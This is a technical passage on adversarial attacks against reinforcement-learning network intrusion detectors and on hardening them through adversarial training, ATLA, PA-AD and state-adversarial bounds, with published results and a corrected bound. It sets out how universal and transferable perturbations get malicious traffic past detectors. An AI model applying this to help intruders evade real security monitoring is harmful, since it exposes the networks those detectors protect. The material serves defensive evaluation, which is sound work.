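A low FNR under FGSM and BIM may mean that the detector gives the right label throughout the budget, or that the attacks failed to find the observations that fool it. Both attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so they fail when its direction doesn't help them raise the loss. A small gradient doesn't weaken them, because they use only its sign. But if the actor's probability for a label rounds to 1, the computed gradient can be zero or mostly rounding error. The same problem can make a defence look better than it is.

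An earlier experiment by Merzouk's group shows that a detector's measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack used. They trained a detector on NSL-KDD to tell normal traffic from four kinds of attack. Without adversarial changes, it labelled 88% of denial-of-service records correctly. FGSM with ε = 0.1 reduced this to 13%. Untargeted BIM, which should do at least as well as FGSM, left it at 92%, so a test using only that method would have made the detector look robust. When they aimed BIM at the label "normal", the figure fell to 30%.

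FGSM alone also understates some failures in the larger study. DQN with four layers of 256 units missed 48% of attacks on UNSW-NB15 under FGSM and 92% under BIM. For A2C with eight layers of 32 units, the figures were 38% and 71%. The wide A2C network with the 7% result had the same FNR under FGSM and BIM, which could mean that the detector was robust or that its gradients were useless for crafting perturbations.

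Attacks built on other detectors help to tell these apart because they do not use the target's gradients. Merzouk and colleagues built attacks on one detector and ran them against another, leaving out QRDQN because its outputs were incompatible. The FNRs below are for BIM at ε = 0.1, with UNSW-NB15 before the slash and NSL-KDD after it. Where both detectors use the same algorithm, they were trained separately.

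| Attack built on | Against DQN | Against PPO | Against TRPO | Against A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 84 / 63% | 45 / 55% | 32 / 44% | 1 / 39% |
| PPO | 30 / 50% | 43 / 52% | 19 / 43% | 1 / 38% |
| TRPO | 42 / 58% | 47 / 59% | 85 / 67% | 4 / 51% |
| A2C | 28 / 54% | 31 / 58% | 46 / 55% | 10 / 59% |

On UNSW-NB15, attacks made against another detector and transferred to A2C caused an FNR of at most 10%, no better than direct attacks. These attacks bypass A2C's gradients, so they should have done better if A2C had weaknesses that its gradients didn't reveal. This is only moderate evidence that A2C is robust there, because attacks can also fail to transfer when the two detectors have learned different rules. An attack made for A2C by other means might still work.

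Attacks built on one TRPO detector made another miss 85% of malicious records on UNSW-NB15, while direct BIM attacks on TRPO averaged only about 39% across all network sizes. The transfer test probably used large networks, which would explain the gap. The direct attack on the largest TRPO network reached 90%, and the transfer results for DQN and A2C detectors are also close to the direct results for their largest networks. If the test did use large networks, we can learn little from it about the small TRPO networks that seemed so robust.

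Merzouk and colleagues conclude that an attacker gains considerably from knowing which algorithm a detector uses. On UNSW-NB15 that is true of DQN, which had an FNR of 84% when the attack came from another DQN and 28% to 42% otherwise. On NSL-KDD the corresponding figures were 63% and 50% to 58%, so keeping the algorithm secret would have helped very little. Every pairing on NSL-KDD produced an FNR of at least 38%, which also limits how much a vote among such detectors could help. According to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), attacks on game-playing agents also transfer between algorithms. Those designed for DQN kept much of their effect against A2C and PPO agents, while those designed for A2C still cut the other agents' returns but had to be applied more often.

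### What the comparison leaves open

The NSL-KDD results have a further complication, which is that those detectors missed many attacks before anyone tampered with the traffic. An F1 score of F allows a clean FNR of up to

1 − F / (2 − F)

and the detector reaches this limit if it raises no false alarms. The smallest A2C network had an F1 score of 0.83 on NSL-KDD, so its clean FNR could have been as high as 29%. Under FGSM it was 38%. The attack may have added as little as nine percentage points, or as many as 38. For the A2C network with the 7% result on UNSW-NB15, the limit is 11%, so the attack may have added nothing at all.

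A detector can also have a low FNR because it labels inputs malicious too readily. One that labelled everything malicious would have an FNR of zero under any attack. The clean F1 scores rule out a bias that extreme, but a milder one would still make a detector look more robust than it is.

The FNR that Merzouk and colleagues measured is not a bound on robustness in either direction, although they describe their results as a lower bound. They reason that real attackers cannot change every feature, so real detectors can only do better. That freedom does make their simulated attacker stronger than a real one, but relying on FGSM and BIM makes it weaker than the best attacker with the same freedom, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The study also left each algorithm's own settings largely untuned, so some of the apparent difference between A2C and PPO might come from their default settings.

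The study gives fairly good evidence that replacing DQN with A2C is not a defence, though the switch may be worth trying before spending money on one. Explaining why some of these detectors resisted the attacks would require testing them against other kinds of attack.

### One change for all traffic

One such attack is a universal perturbation, a single fixed change that the attacker computes before the intrusion begins and adds to every malicious flow. FGSM and BIM instead need a new gradient calculation for each flow, which is awkward once the intruder is sending traffic.

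Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2025 on their DQN detector, which was 99.78% accurate on clean traffic. They compared a basic universal perturbation with an improved one, chosen so that the perturbation itself, more than the underlying flow, would determine the detector's output. They derived each from about 600 training flows and averaged the results over 80 repetitions. All the attacks obeyed their rules on modifiable and recalculated features. The FNRs are approximate:

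| L∞ budget | FGSM and BIM | Basic universal | Improved universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.025 | 20% | 35% | 70% |
| 0.040 | 40% | 40% | 90% |

In the last row, FGSM and BIM, which tailor the change to each flow, got 40% of malicious flows past the detector, while a single universal change got 90% past it. An attacker who can tailor the change to each flow could also use the same change every time, so the best tailored attack must do at least as well as the best universal one. For at least half of the malicious flows, therefore, a change that fools the detector existed within the budget and BIM did not find it. Part of the reason may be how BIM handled the feature rules. Still, this is the clearest available demonstration that a detector with a moderate FNR under FGSM and BIM can fail almost completely under another attack. The result concerns a DQN detector, so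 it does not prove that A2C's 7% is misleading, but it is a good reason not to rely on that figure.

Four universal perturbations adapted from earlier research on images were less effective than the improved one. Two levelled off at an FNR of about 45% and two at about 75%. Test results therefore depend heavily on which universal perturbation the tester picks.

In their 2026 follow-up, Zhang and colleagues looked for perturbations that move each flow well inside the region the detector labels benign, so that similar flows end up there too. They switched to an L2 budget, so these results are not directly comparable with the table above. At a budget of 0.04, all the universal perturbations they compared caused an FNR of about 20%. At 0.09, the new perturbation and the improved 2025 version both reached 72%. At larger budgets the new perturbation was more effective, and above 0.13 it reduced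 the detector's F1 score to below 0.3, which implies an FNR of more than about 80% if false alarms stay rare.

A refined version shifted more of the budget to the features that most influence the detector's output. It worked best when it considered only the top three features, and added roughly ten percentage points at small budgets. The new attacks reached an FNR of about 78% on UNSW-NB15 with L2 budgets up to 0.15, but only about 43% on NSL-KDD with budgets up to 0.45.

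Zhang and colleagues also attacked a PPO and an A2C detector, each with four layers of 64 units. On both, the new perturbation beat the 2025 one, and the refined version did better still. These results show that actor-critic detectors are open to the same kind of attack, but not whether A2C resisted it better than DQN, because they rank the attacks and not the detectors. The perturbations also kept some of their effect, which Zhang and colleagues call "decent", when transferred between four detectors (two DQNs of different sizes, the PPO and the A2C) at a budget of 0.15. An intruder might therefore prepare a perturbation on their own detector and use it against somebody else's without seeing that model.

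### The baseline to record before hardening

A defender should measure the unprotected detector in several ways, because each result helps to check the others. The tests should cover several budgets, from well below the one in the threat model to well above it, since the FNR may stay flat and then jump. If there is time to train the detector more than once, the spread between runs shows how large an improvement has to be to stand out from ordinary variation in training.

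Random noise belongs in the baseline as a control. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes it to test whether unstructured noise is enough to cause failures, in which case the success of a sophisticated attack proves little. But good results under noise are not evidence of safety. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), hardened PPO agents in a simulated car task incurred safety costs of 0.1 to 15 under random noise and 65 to 72 under an attack learned by watching the agent.

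A tester can also use the critic to attack a network defence agent. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses a simulated running robot, describes an attack that changes the actor's observation so that the actor picks an action the critic rates as poor. The critic still sees the true observation. This means the tester can aim for lasting damage, whereas an attack on the actor alone is aimed only at changing the action.

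The table below is for a flow detector, with a final row for defence agents. Each attack row needs one result per budget.

| Test | What to record | What should raise suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Clean traffic | FNR and FPR | A high FNR here, since later figures include it |
| Random noise within the budget | FNR | About the same FNR as FGSM: the gradients may be useless |
| FGSM, then BIM or PGD | FNR for each | A lower FNR under BIM or PGD than under FGSM: the attack is badly set up |
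| Attacks built on substitute detectors, with the same algorithm and with others | FNR for each substitute | A higher FNR than under direct attack |
| At least two universal perturbations | FNR for each | A higher FNR than under BIM or PGD: the tailored attack is too weak |
| Attacks that obey the threat model's limits on real traffic | FNR | A higher FNR than in the unconstrained tests: the budget leaves out something the attacker can do |
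| Defence agents only: attacks through the actor and through the critic | Average return per episode, with and without the attack | No greater loss than under random noise |

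## Training on attacked observations

Adversarial training attacks a detector's observations while the detector learns. *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) reports that other researchers later broke most of the many defences against manipulated inputs, and that adversarial training is the main one that has held up.

### The objective and the training loop

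For a flow detector, the aim is to find actor parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in B(x) of J(x′, y) ]

B(x) is the set of observations that the threat model lets the attacker produce from x, and J is the loss that FGSM and PGD try to raise. The inner maximisation finds the most damaging observation for the current actor. The outer minimisation adjusts the actor to reduce that damage. For a network defence agent, whose decisions have consequences, the return takes the place of the loss:

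max over θ of min over ν of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], where aₜ is drawn from π(a | ν(xₜ))

Here ν is the attacker's rule for turning the real observation into a false one. The inner problem is usually too hard to solve exactly when the detector is a neural network, so training programs approximate the solution with an attack such as PGD. The detector therefore learns to resist the attacks PGD finds, which may not be the worst ones.

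For an A2C flow detector, one pass of the loop goes like this:

1. **Collect.** The program draws a batch of flows x with their true labels y.
2. **Attack.** It selects some of the flows and runs PGD on each, holding the actor's parameters fixed. The result is x′. For the remaining flows, x′ = x.
3. **Act.** The actor reads x′ and draws a label a from its probabilities π(a | x′).
4. **Reward.** The program compares a with y and pays +1 or −1. The true label stays the same, because a disguised attack is still an attack.
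5. **Compute the advantage.** With γ near zero, A = r − V(x′).
6. **Update.** The actor moves in the direction A · ∇θ log π(a | x′), and the critic reduces (r − V(x′))². The next batch needs new attacks, because the actor has changed.

A defence agent follows the same steps in a simulator, where the network responds to each action and the advantage covers several time steps.

The last step must compute log π(a | x′), because the actor chose a after receiving the attacked observation x′. An easy mistake is to use the clean observation x instead, which reinforces or discourages a decision the actor never made. PPO uses each batch for several updates, so its ratio must compare the old and new probabilities of a on the same x′. The attacks also become slightly out of date as these updates change the policy.

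The linear actor from the FGSM example can illustrate a single update. With ε = 0.10, the attack moved a malicious flow to (0.50, 0.30, 0.40), where the score was −0.05 and the probability of "malicious" was 0.49. Suppose the actor draws "benign" and receives a reward of −1. If the critic has learned the expected reward for this attacked flow, −0.025, the advantage is −0.975. With a learning rate of 0.5, the update changes the weights from (2.0, −1.5, 1.0) to about (2.12, −1.43, 1.10) and the constant from −1.0 to −0.76. The attacked flow now scores 0.31, so the attack fails.

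This repair is crude, because the actor catches the flow only through a rise of at least 0.24 in all scores. Any benign flow that used to score between −0.24 and 0 now causes a false alarm. The absolute weights also add up to 4.64 instead of 4.5, so an attacker with the same budget can move the score slightly further. Benign flows in later batches push the scores back down, and the actor then has to learn weights that separate the scores of benign and attack traffic by more than the attacker can move them.

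### Choices inside the loop

The critic could read either the clean or the attacked observation, since the deployed detector doesn't need the critic. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) got worse results when they trained on the clean observation instead of the attacked one, but they changed the input for the actor and the advantage function together, so the result is weak evidence about the critic alone. In principle, the critic can read the clean observation as long as it learns from rewards earned under attack, because it serves only as a baseline for judging the actor's choice. The actor has to train on what it will see in use. Giving both networks the attacked observation is simpler and has better experimental support.

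The loss that the attack maximises matters more. For a flow detector, the natural choice is J with the true label. Using the detector's own label instead is a mistake, because the attack pushes flows that the detector has already misclassified back towards the right answer. For a defence agent, the attack can work through the actor or the critic, as in the baseline tests. Schott and colleagues give a general form in which the attack maximises the difference between the outputs for the original and altered observations, measured for instance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

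Training against attacks based on the critic has worked poorly. In tests on a PPO agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot, one such attack lowered the average score from 5,687 to 4,934, while a learned adversary with the same budget lowered it to −872. An agent trained against the weaker attack encounters few observations that would seriously reduce its score.

The share of attacked samples sets the balance between clean and attacked performance. If λ is that share, the detector in effect minimises

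(1 − λ) · J(x, y) + λ · J(x′, y)

No value of λ suits every detector. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained a malware classifier on a mixture of clean and attacked samples, and its clean accuracy dropped in some runs. They attributed the drop partly to the mixture and partly to the network forgetting what it had learned earlier. Adjusting the ratio made the drop much smaller. A sensible way to choose λ is to do a few short training runs with different shares of attacked samples and score each on both clean and attacked validation traffic.

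Training usually starts with a small ε, because an untrained actor cannot yet tell clean flows apart. If strong attacks blur the difference from the beginning, the actor may settle on giving every flow the same label. With 62% benign traffic and rewards of +1 and −1, labelling everything benign earns an average of 0.24 per flow, which is hard to beat when the features seem uninformative. A simple schedule keeps ε at zero for n₀ updates, raises it in a straight line until update n₁, and then holds it at the full budget:

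ε(n) = ε_max · (n − n₀) / (n₁ − n₀), for n between n₀ and n₁

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) uses a schedule of this shape in a PPO method for agents that find their way around one another. The schedule controls the weight of a penalty for decisions that change under attack. The attack budget is a separate setting.

Whether to attack benign traffic during training depends on the threat model. An intruder trying to stay hidden has no reason to make benign flows look malicious, but someone who wants to overwhelm the security team with false alarms does, if they can alter other people's traffic. Defending against both is harder. With an L∞ budget of ε, if the attacker can alter only malicious flows, a detector is unable to classify both a benign and a malicious flow correctly under every attack only when the two lie within ε of each other. If the attacker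 can alter both kinds, this happens at any distance up to 2ε, because both flows can be moved to the same point.

Attacking only malicious flows also has a drawback, because the detector may learn to treat signs of manipulation, such as odd combinations of features, as evidence that a flow is malicious. This helps when real attackers leave the same signs, but not when they produce traffic with consistent features, and it can cause false alarms when a slow link delays ordinary packets. Adding ordinary delays and padding to some benign training flows reduces the reward the detector gets from this shortcut.

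### A second agent that learns to attack

PGD attacks each observation separately. A better attacker would plan ahead, accepting a small effect now to lead the defence agent into a much worse position later. Zhang, Chen and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent that crosses a grid towards a target while avoiding traps. The adversary can change the agent's observed position to a neighbouring square. The agent's policy is optimal without interference and contains no neural network, yet the adversary can repeatedly lead it into a trap. A policy that also uses earlier observations and actions almost eliminates the problem.

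Their training method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), trains a second network to attack the agent. The two take turns:

1. The adversary stays fixed. The agent acts on the observations that the adversary has altered, and PPO updates the agent.
2. The agent stays fixed. The adversary reads the real observation x and proposes a change Δ, which the program clips to the budget. The agent acts on the result. Whenever the agent receives a reward r, the adversary receives −r, and PPO updates the adversary.

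Because the agent is fixed, the adversary can treat it as part of the environment and learn to attack it through ordinary reinforcement learning, without access to the agent's gradients. In theory, the adversary's optimal policy is the most damaging attack possible within the budget, but a trained network only approximates it.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested ATLA on four simulated walking or running robots. The table gives the average score on clean observations, then the lowest average score across six kinds of attack. "Memory" means a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier observations. The last row adds a penalty for decisions that change when observations are altered within the attack budget.

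| Training | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker, ε = 0.05 | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Ant, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| No attacks, memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,696 / −513 |
| Critic-based attack | 2,755 / 291 | 4,058 / 733 | 5,241 / 447 | 3,469 / −672 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
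| ATLA, memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| ATLA, memory, penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Training against the critic-based attack gave Hopper and Walker lower worst-case scores than no adversarial training. ATLA raised the worst-case score on every robot, but the score stayed close to zero on Ant, where the adversary has to choose a change to 111 numbers at once. Recurrent networks improved robustness little by themselves, although Schott and colleagues list them among the designs that help. Combining them with ATLA improved the worst-case score on all four robots.

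Later the same year, *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced an attack called PA-AD that lowered these scores. PA-AD splits the adversary's job in two. A learning agent called the director chooses how to shift the victim's action probabilities, for example towards one particular action. A gradient-based routine then searches for the observation within the budget that shifts them furthest in that direction. (Sun and colleagues call this routine the "actor", but it is unrelated to the actor in an actor-critic agent.) The director has less to learn than ATLA's adversary because an agent usually has far fewer actions than observation features. PA-AD needs the victim's gradients, but a defender running the training already has them.

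The difference is largest when the observation is an image. On the Atari game RoadRunner, an A2C agent scored about 34,400 without an attack. An adversary of ATLA's type had no visible effect on the score, while PA-AD, given the same amount of training, reduced it to about 2,800.

Sun and colleagues then attacked the strongest ATLA agents, shown in the last row of the table above. They also trained new agents against PA-AD and called this training method PA-ATLA.

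| Agent and attack | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA, worst of the original six attacks | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 | 3,765 |
| ATLA, under PA-AD | 1,232 | 1,224 | 2,576 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA, worst of five attacks including PA-AD | 1,529 | 2,248 | 3,840 | 2,986 |

ATLA's Ant agent had looked fairly robust under hundreds of adversaries, but PA-AD, a new attack with the same budget, removed nearly all of its score. PA-ATLA is a clear improvement and also has slightly better clean scores. However, its Hopper agent scored 2,521 under PA-AD, which it had trained against, and only 1,529 under the older learned adversary. The agent had apparently adapted somewhat to the attack used in training, and a future attack could lower PA-ATLA's scores as PA-AD lowered ATLA's.

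Some recent work has gone back to simpler opponents. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* trains PPO agents on attacks from a frozen source, which does not change during training. It combines these attacks with two penalties that keep decisions stable when the observation changes slightly. A frozen opponent makes learning easier, but it cannot adapt to weaknesses that the agent develops as it learns.

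Against a flow detector with two labels, PA-AD's director would have almost nothing to decide, because the attacker always wants "benign" and one flow doesn't affect the next. PA-AD therefore becomes much the same as a targeted PGD attack. Planning ahead is useful against network defence agents, where an early false reading can leave an intruder in place. Against these agents, the adversary would have to choose among the intruder's feasible actions instead of adding a vector Δ to the alerts.

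### Results on malware and network traffic

A learned attacker can also be useful against an ordinary classifier if following the gradient does not produce feasible attacks. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used one to harden a supervised malware detector in a commercial antivirus product. The detector reads a report of what a program did in an isolated test environment, including the files it opened, the registry keys it changed and the system functions it looked up. Their method, AutoRobust, trains a reinforcement learning agent to edit these reports until the detector misclassifies them.

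The agent may add entries of any kind and replace most kinds, but it may not remove any. It may not replace system functions, since that could break the malware. When a file name changes in one place, it changes throughout the report. After each round of attacks, the detector trains on the original and edited reports together. After 15 rounds, a new attacker trained from scratch tests the detector.

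The data came from 17,600 malicious programs in three families and 8,600 harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded with up to 1,000 or 2,000 edits to a report. Reports averaged about 1,000 entries.

| Task | Training | Clean accuracy | Success, 1,000 edits | Success, 2,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious or harmless | Ordinary | 99.0% | 73.8% | 80.2% |
| | Gradient-based attacks | 99.1% | 72.2% | 71.8% |
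| | AutoRobust | 99.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Which family | Ordinary | 98.8% | 100% | 99.8% |
| | Gradient-based attacks | 98.8% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| | AutoRobust | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The result is striking, even though the attack success rate did not always reach zero, as the paper's text says it did. The ban on removing entries probably explains much of it, because an attacker who can obscure the evidence but not delete it leaves the detector something to rely on. In the version that identifies malware families, the detector came to rely most on system functions, which the attacker cannot replace. A flow detector can do equally well only if the features beyond the attacker's control carry enough information. Li's detectors lost 7 to 14 percentage points of clean accuracy when limited to such features.

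The comparison also favours AutoRobust because the attacker in the final test could make the same kinds of edits as the attacker in training. This is reasonable for judging practical risk, since those edits were meant to cover everything a real attacker could do without rewriting the source code. The gradient-based training prepared the detector for changes that no working program would produce. Dyrmishi and colleagues saw a similar failure with their malware detector, although the same kind of training stopped every feasible attack on their botnet detector. Feasible attacks are therefore safer to train on. Unconstrained attacks take less computation, but a detector trained on them needs testing against feasible attacks before anyone relies on it.

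Editing reports also made the training feasible, because running every altered program would have taken years. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues confirmed on a few real programs that such edits can be made without breaking the malware.

In *Protecting network intrusion detection systems from evasion attacks*, Debicha (2023) tested adversarial training on a supervised neural network using network traffic. He varied the share of attacked samples and also measured how the training affected performance on clean traffic. In later chapters, he compared adversarial training with separate detectors for manipulated traffic. He concluded that these detectors reduce the effect of attacks efficiently but make the system more complex.

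In *Adapting Under Fire*, Rivas, Saika and colleagues (2025) kept updating an ordinary traffic classifier against an attacker after its initial training. The attacker, trained with DQN, PPO or A2C, changes fields in malicious packets, such as the time-to-live and the window size, so that the attack still works. A second agent defends the classifier by choosing how to update it. It can train the classifier on the latest samples, request labels for uncertain ones, give more weight to recent data, or let the classifier label new samples itself. Two or three updates with 25 to 30 samples each raised the classifier's accuracy by 30%.

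That is encouraging for a team that cannot retrain from scratch after every new attack. But the defending agent is rewarded for accuracy on test data, so the gain needs to be confirmed on traffic that was not used to compute the reward. Letting the classifier label its own samples is also risky, because a malicious packet that it confidently misclassifies could enter the training data as benign.

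None of these experiments hardened an actor-critic detector. Rivas and colleagues used actor-critic agents as the attackers. Zhang and colleagues attacked several reinforcement learning detectors with universal perturbations in 2026, but they list no experiments with an adversarially trained detector. Very few researchers seem to have trained an A2C, PPO or soft actor-critic (SAC) detector on perturbed traffic and measured it with and without attacks. The case for doing so relies on results from the supervised detectors, which closely resemble flow detectors, and from the simulated robots, which are much less similar to network defence agents.

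Judging by its description, *SA3C-ID* comes closest to training on attacked observations. It is an intrusion detector built with SAC, a method that also rewards the actor for keeping its choices varied, and its adversarial training involves an attacker agent and a defender agent. However, researchers also use "adversarial training" for methods in which the adversary never alters an observation, so the attacker in SA3C-ID may not alter observations either.

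### AE-RL: choosing hard samples

One such method is AE-RL (adversarial environment using reinforcement learning), by Caminero and colleagues. It trains two DQN agents, a classifier and a selector. The classifier labels a connection and earns 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The selector chooses the category of traffic for the next training sample and loses a point whenever the classifier is right, so it learns to pick categories that the classifier often mislabels. This helps the classifier learn to detect rare attacks, which random sampling would seldom select. AE-RL doesn't alter the samples, so the classifier is not trained on manipulated traffic.

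In an appendix to his thesis, Merzouk reports his group's attacks on an AE-RL detector trained on NSL-KDD, the same detector whose results for denial-of-service traffic differed so much between attack methods. The budget was 0.1 on standardised features, which for a numerical feature means a tenth of a standard deviation rather than a tenth of its range.

The version with two labels had an FNR of 21% and an FPR of 7% on clean records. FGSM raised these to 28% and 39%. Under BIM, the FPR rose to 44% but the FNR fell to 9%, so the detector caught more attacks than it had on clean records. BIM may have pushed each record away from the label the detector had given it, which would have corrected the labels of many missed attacks. Both methods also altered benign records, which explains the added false alarms and the fall in overall accuracy from 85% to 67% under FGSM and 76% under BIM.

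The five-label version allowed a more realistic test, in which the attack targeted the label "normal". The table shows the percentage of each kind of attack that the detector labelled normal.

| Kind of attack | Clean | Targeted FGSM | Targeted BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 9% | 68% | 69% |
| Probing | 18% | 81% | 85% |
| Remote access | 70% | 89% | 89% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 74% | 81% | 80% |

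The detector missed most of the last two kinds even without manipulation. Both are very rare in the data, a problem the selector had not solved. For the two common kinds, a small targeted change got most attacks past the detector. Merzouk's group did not attack a similar detector trained without the selector, so we can't tell from their results whether choosing hard samples helps or harms robustness. The results do show that a detector can be called "adversarial" without resisting manipulated observations.

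### How adversarial training fails

A detector can learn to defeat the training attack without becoming robust. FGSM uses the gradient at a single point, so the actor can reduce its training loss either by classifying every observation within the perturbation budget correctly or by making its loss so sharply curved near each training sample that the gradient no longer points towards an effective perturbation. The second outcome leaves the detector vulnerable to PGD. Training against PGD with several steps and random starting points makes that outcome less likely. If the FNR under FGSM falls during training but stays high under a longer PGD attack, the training attack is too weak.

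Another remedy is to vary the perturbations used in training, and the two studies that tried this for reinforcement learning and intrusion detection each used more than one source of perturbation. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes early work by Kos and colleagues that mixed FGSM perturbations with random noise, and reports that the agents' resistance was stable across perturbations of different sizes. In the ATLA study, Zhang, Chen and colleagues say that adding attacked images to the training data of game-playing agents was not very successful. Both assessments can be right, since the survey refers to resistance to attacks of the same kind as those used in training, while the ATLA study considered much stronger ones.

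Haroon and Ali's *Ensemble Adversarial Training Based Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* generates training examples for supervised intrusion detectors with FGSM, PGD, JSMA and a momentum version of iterative FGSM, and divides the attacks into seen and unseen. Any evaluation of a hardened detector needs this division, because a good score on the training attack may only show that the detector recognises that attack. The unseen attack should also work differently from the training attack, so a universal perturbation or an attacker that sends real packets is a much better test than PGD with another step size.

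When the attacker used in training also learns, testing the detector on attacks held out from that attacker is not enough. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out that attacks produced by the same policy follow the same patterns, which the detector may have learned, so they trained a new attacker against the finished detector. PA-AD's success against ATLA agents suggests that the new attacker should also use a different method.

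Learning can also become unstable, because every update to the detector changes the attacks it trains on. The detector can repeatedly fix one weakness and reopen an earlier one. Keeping some attacks from earlier rounds in the training data reduces this risk. Results can also vary considerably between training runs, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained 21 agents for each setting and reported the one with median robustness. PPO may need particular attention in a flow detector, since Merzouk's larger PPO networks were unstable even without attacks. A team that trains several detectors should choose among them using validation attacks and keep the final test attacks separate. Otherwise, the chosen detector's score will overstate its robustness.

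A perfect test result does not guarantee that a detector will resist untested attacks. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the success rate of that attack on similar traffic is probably below 0.3%, but a different attack might succeed every time. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues prove that a detector resists an attacker with a given set of abilities with probability p exactly when the best possible attacker using those abilities succeeds with probability 1 − p. Training may produce a weaker attacker than the best possible one, so a measured success rate of zero shows only that the trained attacker failed to evade the detector.

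## Training against the worst observation within a bound

Adversarial training prepares a detector for the attacks found during training. Related methods are meant to limit the damage from every observation in a given set, including those no attack has found. Nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from Atari games and simulated robots.

### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

The group that later developed ATLA set out the theory in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020). A Markov decision process is the standard model of a reinforcement learning problem, with states, actions, rewards and rules for moving between states. The state-adversarial version (SA-MDP) adds a set B(x) of allowed observations around each true state x. At every step an adversary picks a false observation ν(x)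 from this set. The agent draws its action from π(a | ν(x)), but the reward and next state still depend on the true x.

If the actor is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, as in ATLA. Zhang and colleagues prove that a strongest adversary exists and that it never needs to randomise. The value it leaves the agent satisfies

Ṽ(x) = min over x̃ in B(x) of Σₐ π(a | x̃) · E[r + γṼ(x′)]

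If the right-hand side is applied repeatedly, starting from any guess for Ṽ, the estimates converge to the correct Ṽ, at least when there are few enough states to list.

Finding the best actor is harder, as a small example shows. An agent in one of three states can either stay or move on. It earns a reward of 1 for moving on from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3. The adversary can make any state look like any other, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

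| Policy | Value with no attack, from states 1 / 2 / 3 | Value under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Move on from 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Toss a coin | 50 / 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 / 50 |
| Always stay | 0 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 / 33.0 / 33.3 | 33.7 / 33.0 / 33.3 |

The policy that is best without an attack earns nothing under attack, because the adversary can always trigger the wrong action. No deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin-flip policy from all three states. No policy is best from every state, because to earn 100 from states 2 and 3 the agent has to stay whatever it observes, and it then earns nothing in state 1. These results cover only policies that react to the current observation, and an agent with memory may do better.

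The trouble in this example comes from states that look alike but need different actions. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) use a variant in which no allowed change alters the best action. A policy that is best under attack then exists, and it is also the best policy without attacks. They consider this assumption realistic for most practical tasks. Intrusion detection may well be an exception, since attackers aim to make malicious traffic look benign.

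### How much value an attack can remove

Suppose a false observation changes the actor's probabilities. The total variation distance measures the size of the change:

D(x, x̃) = ½ Σₐ |π(a | x) − π(a | x̃)|

With two labels, this is simply the change in the probability of "malicious". Let D be the largest such distance over all states x and all allowed x̃, and let R be the largest reward or penalty for a single step. Zhang and colleagues state that the strongest attack lowers the value of any state by at most αD, where

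α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R

This constant is slightly wrong. The proof relies on an inequality with two terms and omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from the first. With the factor restored, the constant becomes

α = 2R/(1 − γ)²

The same result follows from a short argument. A false observation moves at most D of the actor's probability from better actions to worse ones. The best and worst possible returns differ by at most 2R/(1 − γ), so one false observation lowers the expected return by at most D times that difference. The attacker can repeat this at every step, and the discount factors sum to 1/(1 − γ), so the total loss is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the maximum loss from one false observation.

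The error matters most for intermediate values of γ. For example, an agent with γ = 0.5 might earn +1 per step until its first mistake and −1 per step from then on. If an attack raises the chance of a mistake from 0 to 1% per step, the agent's value falls from 2 to about 1.921, a loss of 0.079. The published bound allows a loss of only 0.06, while the corrected one allows 0.08.

The correction hardly changes anything for either kind of network security agent, but the bound means something very different for each. The table assumes rewards between −1 and +1.

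| | Flow detector, γ = 0 | Defence agent, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Published α | 2 | 19,802 |
| Corrected α | 2 | 20,000 |
| Largest loss that is possible at all | 2 | 200 |
| Bound tells us nothing once D reaches | 1 | 0.01 |

The bound is tight for a flow detector. A malicious flow that the detector catches with probability p gives an expected reward of 2p − 1, so lowering p by D reduces the expected reward by exactly 2D. In the FGSM example, the attack with ε = 0.10 lowered p from 0.60 to 0.49, which reduced the expected reward by 0.22. The bound also holds for each flow separately, so a defender can average it over a test set instead of relying on the worst flow. It is less useful if the detector always picks the more likely label, because D is then either 0 or 1 and the bound implies only that the reward does not fall if no label changes.

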